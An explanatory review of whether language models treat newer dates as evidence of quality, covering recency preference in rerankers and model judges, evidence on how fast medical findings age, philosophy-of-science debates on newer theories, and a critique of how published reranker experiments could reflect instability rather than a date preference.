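# Do language models treat newer evidence and ideas as better?

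## What does it mean to treat newness as a sign of quality?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People now rely on them to find, rank and summarise research, almost all of which carries a date. A model shows a *recency preference* when it rates or ranks a text more highly, or chooses it over another, because its stated date is newer.

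Suppose a doctor asks a model which of two trials to believe about whether a dietary supplement prevents hip fractures. One, dated 1995, found that it does. The other, dated 2024, found no effect. The model picks the 2024 trial. We can't tell from this choice alone whether the model reasoned well. If the later trial enrolled ten times as many patients, the model picked the stronger trial, which happened to be newer. If people's diets have changed since 1995, both trials may be right about their own time, and the later one fits today's patients better. But if the trials match in size and method, and swapping their years would reverse the model's answer, then the model chose based on the date, and that preference needs its own justification.

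### Four behaviours that share one name

Researchers use the phrase "recency bias" for at least four different behaviours, and any of them could lead the model to the 2024 study.

One of the four behaviours is the recency preference. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that invented publication dates alone changed how *rerankers*, models that reorder search results by relevance, ordered a list. *The Silent Judge* (2025) and a later version of the same work, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), report a similar preference in *model judges*, language models that decide which of two answers is better. Only this behaviour is directly a newer-is-better prior, meaning an assumption in favour of the later text before the model has weighed what either text contains.

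The phrase can also refer to position in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. An *order effect* is a tendency to give more weight to what comes first or last, whatever its date. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, tended to give answers that appeared near the end of the prompt. If a doctor pastes in studies in chronological order, the 2024 trial comes last, and a model with the same tendency would favour it without using its date.

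Models do not all share the same preference, though. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested a small version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and found that it favoured whichever note came first in the prompt. Each prompt held two short notes that recommended different answers, such as Agile and Waterfall, two ways of managing a project. One note was presented as an older official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Fitch tested each pair of answers four ways, changing which note came first and which answer the newer note recommended. Any preference for the word "Waterfall" then affects both sides of the comparison equally and cancels out, so Fitch could measure the effects of framing and order separately.

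In the cleanest condition, giving an answer the "update" framing instead of the "guideline" framing multiplied its odds by about eight, while moving it from second place to first multiplied them by about 1.7. The order effect ranged from about 1.4 to nearly 6 across ten prompt formats that worded the same disagreement differently. The framing figure comes from 13 word pairs and one model, and it does not isolate the effect of the date, since the two notes differed in authority as well as age. The design still shows why order needs its own control. In a chronological bibliography, a preference for later or earlier entries would look like a preference for newer or older work.

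*Memorised knowledge*, which is what a model can state from training alone, without a search or a supplied document, is uneven across time. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), models had to identify overruling relationships in 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They did worse on historical cases than on modern ones, which the researchers attribute to a temporal bias in training. But in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered French trivia questions about history, or about no particular period, better than questions about the 2000s to the 2020s. The researchers suggest this may be because older facts recur in encyclopedias and teaching materials, while news and media events leave a patchier record. *TiEBe* (2025), which tested recall of notable world events, found fairly steady accuracy for 2015 to 2022 and then a marked drop for 2023 to 2025,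 the years around the end of the tested models' training data.

The amount of discussion each fracture trial attracted could matter more than its year. If hundreds of articles in the training data describe the 2024 result and almost none mention the 1995 one, a model may choose the later trial even with both dates removed.

The last behaviour occurs during *retrieval*, the search step that fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that three AI answer engines cited with the pages that Google returned, and found that the AI engines' pages were newer. On consumer electronics, the median page was 62 to 90 days old, depending on the engine, compared with 130 days for Google. The difference could equally reflect a preference for new dates or the searches the engines ran.

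Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, give a reason to take the search explanation seriously. They collected answers to commercial questions over 90 days and replayed the questions to see which pages each engine had fetched. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, using queries that the model rewrote for each answer. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while properties of the pages themselves, including their age, explained 2.8%. Older pages received slightly fewer citations, but that effect failed one of the study's five robustness checks. If a search for the supplement returns the 2024 trial and misses the 1995 one, the model never compares the two, but its answer looks the same as if it strongly preferred newer dates.

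Researchers can separate these behaviours by changing the set-up in different ways. They can test for a recency preference by swapping the years without moving the texts, and for an order effect by swapping the positions of the studies. Giving the model both studies directly removes the effect of search. Memorised knowledge is harder to remove, and the surest way is to use studies that cannot have been in the model's training data.

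### Where a model meets a date

Models first encounter dates in their training text, where years appear near verbs, names and events, and they can pick up a sense of "now" from the grammar alone. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looking at the next word. If a model continues with "was", it treats 1960 as the past. For later years, "was" gives way to "is" or "will", and the point where this happens is the model's implied current year. In 13 models that had not yet been trained to be chatbots, that point fell on average within about ten months of the *training cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing.

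A model's training cutoff is often not a single date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that the effective cutoff often differs drastically from the one the developer reports, and that it varies between sources within the same training data. Users also can't rely on the model to report its own cutoff. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 from the developer, April 2024 from the model itself, and both February 2023 and December 2024 from the benchmark's own measurements. A model with an uneven cutoff may present a finding as the latest when later work has replaced it.

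Developers try to correct for this in the instructions they place before a conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), its Claude apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation. Developers who connect their own software to the models do not get that text and have to add a date themselves. The instructions for one later model, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), give its reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026. Anthropic instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone on today's date, and to point users to web search for current news.

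Such an instruction changes only some of a model's behaviour. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the prompt, the models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years. The year implied by their verb tenses moved to the target in only 1.7% of cases, so a model can state the year it was given and still choose tenses that fit the old one.

Users also put dates in their questions, and a model often needs the date to answer correctly. The correct ending to "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how four open models use the year to choose between memorised facts. In the early and middle stages of processing, the year makes the model's internal representation of the player specific to 2010 or 2020.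 Later, the point in the network that produces the answer also draws on the year directly. When the researchers transplanted the representation from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the model's scores shifted towards the club for the transplanted year and barely changed for the player's other clubs. This use of the year is not a bias, because the year identifies which fact the user wants.

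Retrieved documents also contain dates, in a byline, a reference list or a line such as "Published on". Web pages also have *metadata*, information about the page that readers do not normally see. Chen and colleagues had to search hidden tags and structured fields, as well as the visible text, for the publication and modification dates of the pages in their sample. On electronics questions, they found a usable date for 93% of the pages that GPT-4o cited and for about 62% of Google's results. A model receives these dates only if the search software copies them into its prompt. The software may pass on only a paragraph of text, or it may put a date above every result.

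### When a date distorts a judgment

A date distorts a model's judgment when it shifts that judgment more than the information it adds justifies. An experimenter can measure the shift by changing only the date. The shift must then be compared with how much the date reveals about which text is right, which depends on the subject and on what else the model can see.

Suppose that when two trials conflict but otherwise look equally good, the later one proves right six times in ten. A model that is about 60% confident in the 2024 fracture study because of its date is using the date well, but one that is 95% confident for the same reason is overreacting. If the doctor demanded a single study, both models would be right to name the 2024 one, because it is more likely to be correct. So always picking the newer text doesn't by itself show a distortion. The model is at fault if it is too confident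 in the newer text, or if it picks the newer text when better evidence favours the older one.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind to experimental results in biology. A model states how probable a hypothesis is, then updates that probability after each of up to 16 results from related experiments. The researchers compared the size of these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, and expressed the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means that the changes were the right size, and a lower slope means that they were too large. Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.13 when it answered without first reasoning in text, so its changes were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than that,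 but below the 0.89 of a model that the team had trained for the task. On average, every model changed its estimates in the right direction. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to real evidence and still respond far too strongly. It did not vary publication dates, but a model can overreact to a date in the same way.

A paper's date is less useful when the model has more information about the text itself. If a model has only the titles and years of two papers, the later year may indicate better instruments or knowledge of earlier mistakes. A model with both full papers can compare their methods and sample sizes directly, so the year adds less. The same preference for the newer paper could therefore be reasonable when the model has only titles and years, but excessive when it has the full text.

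It also matters where a date comes from. Fang and colleagues point out that most updates to web pages are minor, and that fixing a typo can reset the "last updated" date. That date is therefore almost no evidence of how old the page's claims are, and a model that gives it much weight is making a mistake, even on a subject where fresh information matters.

Some questions call for a recent source, so preferring recent sources is not in itself an error. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) illustrates its test of legal question answering with two cases from German law. In the first, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since January 2025, so the newer text gives the right answer. In the second, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected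 drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. Today's law allows the officer to do so, but that rule took effect only in August 2017, so the order was unlawful and the older text gives the right answer.

The right answer in both cases depends on the *as-of date*, the date for which the answer must hold. A model that always used the newest version of the law would get the tenant's case right and the driver's wrong. Ignoring dates would be no safer, since a model using the pre-2025 text would tell the tenant that a valid objection had failed.

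## When is a publication date good evidence?

A publication date is evidence about a claim if claims of that age are right more or less often than others. There are reasons to trust newer work more and reasons to trust older work more, and their strength depends on the field and on what else the reader knows.

### Why newer work may be more reliable

Researchers planning a 2024 trial can read the 1995 trial and repeat what worked, correct a faulty analysis, or recruit enough patients to settle a question it left open. Pereira and Ioannidis (2011) found signs of such correction in *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of several trials. Data that arrived between 2005 and 2010 indicated smaller effects than the 2005 estimates, with a median fold change of 0.85. They also concluded that most of the statistically significant results reflected real effects, so the newer data mainly changed the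 estimated size of the effects.

Methods improve as well. In *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) scored the quality of the methods in 474 articles on hepatitis and cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). Only 6 of the 110 articles from 1945 to 1964 earned a high score, compared with 106 of the 244 from 1980 to 1999. Part of the rise comes from a change in the kind of research liver specialists publish. The scoring counted every non-randomised study as low quality, and the sample contains no meta-analysis from before 1980.

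An older text can also be wrong today even though it was correct when it was written. This happens through *supersession*, when a later fact, law or finding replaces an earlier one. For instance, the signed-letter requirement in a 2020 guide to German tenancy law was correct until the rule changed in 2025.

### Why older work may be more reliable

Critics have had three decades to find errors in a 1995 trial, but only weeks to find them in a trial from last month. If researchers drop claims that fail, the claims they still use after 30 years should be better than average.

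Survivorship limits this argument. Suppose a field produced 100 studies in 1975 and half of them were right. Over the following decades, researchers discard 40 of the 50 wrong studies and forget 5 of the right ones. Of the 55 studies still in use, 45 are right, or about 82%. If 60 of the 100 studies from this year are right, a 1975 study still in use is more likely to be right than a new one, even though the research of 1975 was worse overall. But a 1975 study that turns up in a database search may never have been checked, in which case its chance of being right is still 50%. A reader can't tell from the year alone whether an old study has survived that scrutiny.

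Many studies, including famous ones, go unchecked for a long time. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* searched for replications of 89 highly cited clinical studies and found one that met its criteria for only 24.

Researchers may keep citing a finding even after it fails a test. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three large projects that had tried to *replicate* published studies, or repeat them to see whether the results appeared again. According to *Pandora's Box*, 39% of the psychology studies produced a significant result the second time, while 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science* replicated. Times Higher Education reported that the papers that failed received on average 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. The gap remained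 after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest in UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* that this may be because journals apply lower standards to more interesting results.

A larger sample gives a somewhat better picture. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after they failed to replicate. They estimated that a paper received about 21 citations a year after the failure, when it would otherwise have received 24, a decline of 14%. The decline grew over time, although other criticism of the same papers may explain some of it. The two results are compatible, because a famous paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than an obscure paper that replicated. Thirty years of citations are therefore weak evidence that a finding has passed a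 test.

### When the content makes the date redundant

A publication date can predict whether a claim is true and still be useless to a reader who knows enough about the claim. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts rain because both depend on air pressure, but someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the rain from the barometer. Philosophers say that the pressure *screens off* the barometer reading.

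The content of a study screens off its date when a reader who knows the content learns nothing more from the date about whether the study's claim is true. In symbols, P(T | C, D) = P(T | C), where T is the claim being true, C is the content and D is the date.

Suppose again that the newer of two conflicting studies is right 60% of the time, and that exactly one of the doctor's two conflicting supplement trials is right. The date then gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of the 2024 trial.

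Now suppose the 1995 researchers chose at random which patients took the supplement. The 2024 researchers compared people who had chosen to take it with people who had not, and those two groups may differ in diet, exercise and much else. Say this difference in design favours the older study by 10 to 1.

The doctor's next step depends on why newer studies tend to be right. Their advantage may have nothing to do with design, perhaps because newer researchers can learn from earlier mistakes. In that case, date and design are separate pieces of evidence, and the doctor can multiply the odds. The odds for the 2024 study are 1.5 × 1/10, or 0.15 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.15/1.15, or about 13%.

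But newer studies may do better only because they usually have better methods. If so, the date adds no evidence once the doctor has examined the methods, so it contributes odds of 1 to 1. The newer study has the worse methods in this case, which leaves odds of 1 to 10 for the 2024 study, a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Multiplying these odds by 1.5 would credit the 2024 study with the usual advantage of newer methods, which it lacks.

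A reader with a strong recency preference might give the date odds of 10 to 1. Those odds cancel the evidence from the design, since 10 × 1/10 = 1, so the reader treats the two studies as equally likely to be right, at 50% each, when the older one has about a 90% chance. The difference between the doctor's two figures, 9% and 13%, is small by comparison, so someone who isn't sure why newer studies do better can use either and be nearly right.

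Odds of 10 to 1 from design alone are realistic in some fields. Ioannidis (2005) checked 45 highly cited claims that a medical treatment worked. Later research contradicted the claim or found a weaker effect for 5 of the 6 non-randomised studies, but for only 9 of the 39 randomised trials. If these were the true error rates, and one study of each kind disagreed, the odds would favour the randomised trial by about 17 to 1:

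(30/39 × 5/6) ÷ (9/39 × 1/6) ≈ 17

Six non-randomised studies are far too few to give a precise figure, but the difference is much larger than the 1.5 to 1 from the date in the example.

A publication date can be useful evidence even after someone has read both papers closely. A trial report from 1995 can't mention its retraction in 1998 or a larger trial from 2010, but a reader who knows the date can infer that such things may have happened. A thorough search for later work can establish whether they did, after which the date provides little further evidence.

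### How quickly medical findings age

How much weight a reader should give a publication date before looking at the content is an empirical question. Medical researchers have tried to answer it by following reviews, individual conclusions and established treatments over time.

Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Systematic reviews gather the trials on a medical question and combine their results, and a typical one in this group covered 13 studies and about 2,700 patients. The researchers looked for signals that a review needed updating: new trials that changed whether a main result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed a harm or another caveat that would affect treatment.

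A signal that an update was needed appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median review lasted 5.5 years without one. The signal came within two years for 23 reviews and before publication for 7. Reviews on heart disease and related subjects reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others. A doctor relying on a ten-year-old review therefore has good reason to look for a newer one, though a signal doesn't mean that the review's main conclusion was false. The researchers also judged the need for an update without consulting specialists in each subject.

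The date of a review's literature search is sometimes better to check than its publication date. Within a year of publication, 15% of the reviews had a signal, but only 4% had one within a year of the end of their literature search. A review can be published long after its authors stop looking for new trials, so a 2024 review with a 2021 search may be less current than a 2023 review with a 2022 search.

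Individual conclusions last longer, at least in liver medicine. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002), Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues selected 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists judged each conclusion without knowing its period, journal or authors. In 2000, 60% still counted as true, 19% as obsolete and 21% as false. The half-life, the time by which half of the conclusions had stopped being true, was 45 years.

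The researchers chose most of the articles by order of publication rather than reputation, so the sample includes papers that almost everyone has forgotten. This makes survivorship bias less of a problem than in a list of classic papers. However, most of the articles come from two selective journals, *The Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*, and conclusions from less selective journals may not last as long.

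A critic pointed out that the estimated half-life could be too long, because a conclusion from 1950 that was false by 2000 might have failed decades earlier. In their 2010 follow-up, Poynard and colleagues estimated the year each conclusion had failed, and the half-life was still 45 years. They also asked specialists to review the judgments in 2009, and only five of the 474 changed.

The follow-up allows a rough test of the idea that time filters out bad conclusions. It estimates that 85% of conclusions survived 20 years and 52% survived 40. This means about 39% of those that lasted 20 years failed in the next 20, compared with 15% in the first 20. If the weak conclusions had failed early, the failure rate should have fallen. The comparison is imperfect, because only articles from before 1970 could reach 40 years, and their methods were generally weaker. Still, it doesn't support the idea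 that a conclusion becomes safer merely by lasting.

The 2002 study also found, contrary to its hypothesis, that conclusions from better studies did not clearly last longer. After 20 years, 87% of conclusions from non-randomised studies survived, compared with 85% from randomised trials and only 57% from meta-analyses. This fits poorly with Ioannidis's finding that non-randomised studies fared much worse. The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the gap. Ioannidis compared each claim with later research on the same question, whereas the liver specialists judged whether a conclusion was still true, so they could accept one that nobody had properly retested.

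Whether a conclusion was positive or negative did matter. Among randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones. If something similar holds for supplements, the doctor has a reason other than its age to doubt the 1995 trial, because it reported a benefit and the 2024 trial did not.

For *A decade of reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) read all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. They found 363 that tested a treatment or procedure doctors already used. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser alternative, which they call a *reversal*. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

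The 40% figure doesn't apply to established medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that someone already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* covers a wider search of 3,017 randomised trials from 2003 to 2017. It reports 396 reversals, about 24% of the 1,644 trials that tested an established practice.

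These studies favour newer work less strongly than they might seem to. In every reversal, a newer trial overturned an older belief, but doctors adopt many practices on the basis of non-randomised data or because the biology seems plausible, according to the paper on the wider search. If a reader can see that only one side has a randomised trial, the date adds much less.

Survivorship can also make new treatments look better than they are. Prasad and colleagues also counted 981 articles about new practices, and in 756 of them (77%) the new practice did better than the standard one. Many new treatments fail in early testing and never reach a leading journal, so the chance that a typical new idea beats standard practice is much lower than 77%.

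### Is the newest theory closest to the truth?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question for whole theories. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) attacked several claims held by *scientific realists*, including that theories in mature sciences are typically close to the truth and that more recent theories are closer than older ones on the same subject. The realists' main argument is that science makes many accurate predictions, which would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

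Laudan's argument against this inference has two premises and two conclusions:

1. A theory can be approximately true only if the main things it describes exist. If there were nothing like genes, no theory of genetics could be close to the truth.
2. Many past theories were successful although, as far as we can now tell, the main things they described do not exist.
3. Therefore, many successful theories were not approximately true.
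4. Therefore, success is not a reliable sign that a theory is approximately true.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Laudan supports with a list of a dozen theories. Chemists once explained the behaviour of heat by a fluid called caloric. Physicists explained light as waves in an invisible medium, the ether, and the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel's version of this theory implied that a disc's shadow should have a bright spot in its centre. Observers found the spot, even though the ether does not exist according to modern physics. Laudan guesses, without offering a count, that for every successful past theory whose objects we still believe in, there are half a dozen whose objects we no longer believe in.

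Many philosophers extend the argument. If most successful past theories were false, today's are probably false too. This is called the *pessimistic induction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains that philosophers disagree about whether Laudan meant to argue for it.

The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Peter Lewis's 2001 objection to the step from the third claim to the fourth. Suppose that 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false theories succeed anyway. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones succeed. Most of the successful theories are false, yet a true theory is 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one. A long list of successful theories that turned out to be false therefore doesn't show that success is poor evidence, because true theories may simply have been rare.

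Laudan also disputes the idea that each new theory keeps what was right in the one before. When physicists accepted relativity, they gave up the ether and the laws that described it. He argues that later theories sometimes fail to explain things that earlier ones predicted correctly. If so, a newer theory can be better overall but worse on a particular point.

In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach replies to the pessimistic induction by arguing that its examples come from the wrong period. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. At a steady rate of doubling, the last *n* doublings contain 1 − 1/2ⁿ of all articles so far. If the number doubles every 20 years, the 40 years before 2010 span two doublings and contain three quarters of all articles up to then. He calculates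 that scientists have done at least 95% of all scientific work since 1915, and at least 80% since 1950.

Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during the first 5% of all scientific work. They have tested their theories far more heavily since then, and Fahrbach finds that the most successful ones have hardly changed in the last 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution, the conservation of mass-energy, and the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases. He concludes that the old failures are not a representative sample for predicting what will happen to today's best theories.

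Laudan's paper does contain a more recent case, outside his list. Until the 1960s, successful geological theories denied that the continents move sideways, but geologists now accept that they do. Fahrbach says that he can tolerate one or two such exceptions because his argument is inductive and doesn't claim a law. A more serious weakness is that he has no precise definition of a "most successful" theory, as he acknowledges. Without one, his supporters can always say that a failed theory was not among the most successful.

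The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two further objections. Brad Wray points out that a scientist in 1890 or 1950 could have made the same argument about the theories of the previous 60 years, some of which were later rejected. The encyclopedia answers that Wray treats every period as equally far from the truth, although later scientists may have better grounds for their confidence. Florian Müller doubts that the number of articles measures progress well, because basic results take less work to establish than advances in a mature field. If he is right, the period since 1950 accounts for 80% of scientific work but much less than 80% of the progress.

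Neither side gives a reader much reason to trust a theory because it is new. On Laudan's view, the latest successful theory may well be false, though that is no reason to go back to the one it replaced, since the failures of caloric and the ether don't make any earlier theory true. On Fahrbach's view, the theories that deserve the most trust have survived decades of intensive testing. Evolution by natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in 1859, easily qualifies, but a theory from last year does not yet. Fahrbach also excludes single clinical studies from his optimism. He cites the failure rate Ioannidis found and says one study is never enough to place a result among the most successful theories.

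The encyclopedia recommends weighing the direct evidence for a theory alongside the record of science as a whole, and argues that past failures elsewhere in science need not weaken a theory with strong evidence of its own. Einstein's general relativity and Aristotle's crystalline spheres have both been accepted theories, but the evidence for relativity is far better, and a reader who knows that evidence should not consider them equally likely to fail.

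### Fields where dates matter, and fields where they do not

Dates matter most when a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it still holds. A statute is the clearest case, because someone can understand every word of it and still not know whether the legislature has since repealed it. But the newest version is not always the right one, as the case of the German driver's blood sample showed.

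Drug safety is similar, because important evidence often arrives after a drug is on the market. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 may not appear in a trial of 2,000. Evidence about benefits can also change. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* gives the example of bevacizumab, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved for advanced breast cancer in 2008 under a faster procedure. Later evidence showed that it did not improve overall survival, and the agency withdrew its approval for that use in November 2011. A treatment guide from 2009 could describe the original evidence accurately and still give advice that doctors should no longer follow. A guide from 2012 deserves more trust on this point, because its authors could use both the earlier and the later evidence.

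At the other extreme, the date of a mathematical proof adds no evidence once a reader has checked the proof. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is about 2,300 years old, and a reader can still check every step. A reader can check the logic of any argument in the same way, but the premises can go out of date. "Most people live in the countryside, so most people live outside cities" is as valid as it was in 1900, but its premise is no longer true worldwide.

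A proof's age is some evidence that it is correct for a reader who can't check it, since other mathematicians have had more time to find a mistake. But even for that reader, age can be misleading. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a gap in 1890. Anyone who followed Heawood's objection could no longer count those years of acceptance in the proof's favour.

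## Do models favour a text because it carries a newer date?

Researchers test for a recency preference by attaching dates, called *date labels*, to a text without changing its content. The main evidence comes from two sets of experiments. In one, models ranked search results with invented dates. In the other, they judged pairs of answers labelled 1950 and 2025. Researchers reported a preference for the newer label in both sets, but the evidence from the answer pairs is much stronger because of how they designed those tests.

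### Invented dates on search results

A reranker usually receives its passages from a faster search program, which finds perhaps a hundred that share words with the query. Fang and colleagues tested seven language models as rerankers: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, two sizes of Llama 3 from Meta, and two sizes of Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. They took queries and passages from the 2021 and 2022 rounds of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, and used the 53 queries from 2021 and the 76 from 2022 for which people had judged the passages' relevance.

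For each query, the model first reordered the top 100 passages without dates, working up the list in overlapping groups of ten. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage. The passage in 100th place got 1 January 2025, and the dates went back one year with each place up the list, to 1 January 1926 for first place. The model reordered this dated list in the same way. Because the less relevant passages had newer dates, a model that ranked only by date would reverse the list.

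No model came close to doing that, but all seven changed their rankings. The average shift ranged from 1.8 places for GPT-4o on the 2021 queries to 5.3 places for the smaller Llama 3 on the 2022 queries. Some passages moved much further, one by 95 places.

The average date in the top ten became later for every model, by between 0.8 years (the larger Qwen2.5 on the 2021 queries) and 4.8 years (the smaller Llama 3 on the 2022 queries). The bottom ten became older by between half a year and two years, and the middle of the list hardly changed. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models treat a recent date as a sign of relevance. They also found that larger models generally changed their rankings less.

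They then ran a simpler experiment with the four Llama and Qwen models and the 2021 queries. Without seeing any dates, each model chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. On average, the smaller Llama 3 switched to the other passage 25% of the time and the larger one 21%. The smaller Qwen2.5 switched 12% of the time and the larger one 9%. But when both passages were highly relevant, the larger Llama 3 switched more often than the smaller one, 30% of the time against 24%.

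### How instability could produce the same results

These results do not establish that the models prefer newer dates, because small random differences between a model's first and second rankings of the passages would produce similar figures.

The top ten passages in the dated list initially have the ten oldest dates, 1926 to 1935, so any passage that moves into the top ten has a later date than the one it replaces, whatever caused the move. If a model swaps the passages in 10th and 15th place, a passage dated 1940 replaces one dated 1935, and the average date in the top ten rises by half a year. One swap per query between 10th and 18th place would be enough to produce the 0.8-year shift measured for the larger Qwen2.5.

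The bottom ten, by contrast, starts with the ten newest dates, so it can only become older. Suppose a model ignored the dates but shuffled the whole list at random for one query in ten. The top ten in a shuffled list would be 45 years newer on average, so the average shift over all queries would be 4.5 years, close to the largest that Fang and colleagues found. The bottom ten would become 4.5 years older and the middle would move by half a year or less, so the results would form a seesaw pattern even though the model had no preference for newer dates.

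In the real results, dates shifted more at the top of the list than at the bottom. For the smaller Llama 3 on the 2022 queries, the top ten became 4.8 years newer and the bottom ten 2.0 years older. The overlapping groups could explain this. A passage that ranks first in each group can climb the whole list in one run, whereas a passage that ranks low drops a few places and stays there. If one passage climbs from 95th place to first for a reason unrelated to its date, the top ten becomes 8.5 years newer, while no other set of ten becomes more than a year older.

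A model could easily rank some passages differently in the dated run even if nobody had added dates, because that run was a second attempt at the task. The undated run started from the order that the fast search program had produced, but the dated run started from the model's own first ranking.

Adding or changing a date can also alter a model's output in no particular direction. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, studied the current date that software often inserts into a model's hidden instructions. They tested six open models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, changing only that date. The correct answers did not depend on it. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. Replacing one random date between 2024 and 2026 with another switched a median of 6.6%, and almost 24% for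 the least stable combination of model and test. The switches mostly cancelled out, so accuracy typically changed by only about two percentage points. Dates in 1970 and 2000 had similar effects to the random recent dates.

These figures come from other tasks and mostly from other models, so we can't subtract them from Fang and colleagues' results. But they show that changing a date can alter many answers without making models favour newer material.

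The experiment with pairs is open to the same objection. The researchers always gave the old date to the passage that the model had chosen, so every switch counted as evidence for a recency preference. Because the passages were equally relevant, many of the original choices were probably close, and a small disturbance could have reversed them. The smaller Llama 3 switched 25% of the time when its chosen passage received the old date. If it would also have switched 20% of the time when that passage received the new date, the effect of the date would be 5 points, rather than the 25 that the published figure suggests.

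Fang and colleagues' significance tests do not help here, because they tested whether the average distance moved and the rate of switching differed from zero. Neither number can be negative, so with enough queries even slight instability gives a significant result.

The results on the 2021 queries hint that the shift towards newer passages reflects more than instability. The smaller Qwen2.5 moved passages by 3.5 places on average, compared with 2.6 for the larger Llama 3. But Qwen's top ten became 2.0 years newer, while Llama's became 2.8 years newer. If the shift depended only on how much each model rearranged the list, Qwen's should have been larger. This is weak evidence, because Llama may have made more of its changes near the top.

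Three additional runs would show whether the models were really following the dates:

- **Identical dates.** With the same date on every passage, any changes must come from the second attempt or the added text.
- **Reversed dates.** With the newest date in first place, instability would make the top ten older, whereas a recency preference would tend to keep the top passages where they are.
- **Shuffled dates.** With dates assigned at random, the researchers could check whether passages with later dates rise more often. Instability alone would produce no such link.

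For the pairs, repeating the test with the two dates swapped would be enough. Fang and colleagues report none of these runs. They may well have found a real recency preference, but their published results can't show how large it is or rule out that it is zero.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite bias in rerankers. It tested them on queries that called for current information, using old and new versions of Wikipedia pages. The rerankers strongly favoured older pages with rich content on the topic of the query, even when the facts in them were obsolete. The versions differed in content, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a date, but it does show that a language model used as a reranker won't necessarily rank newer material highest.

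### Answers labelled 1950 and 2025

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts. They used a *counterbalanced test*, running each comparison twice and swapping the labels the second time. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of factual explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing.

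After each pair of texts, the researchers told the model that one "was written recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". They had made up both dates. In the second run, they swapped the labels but kept the texts in the same positions.

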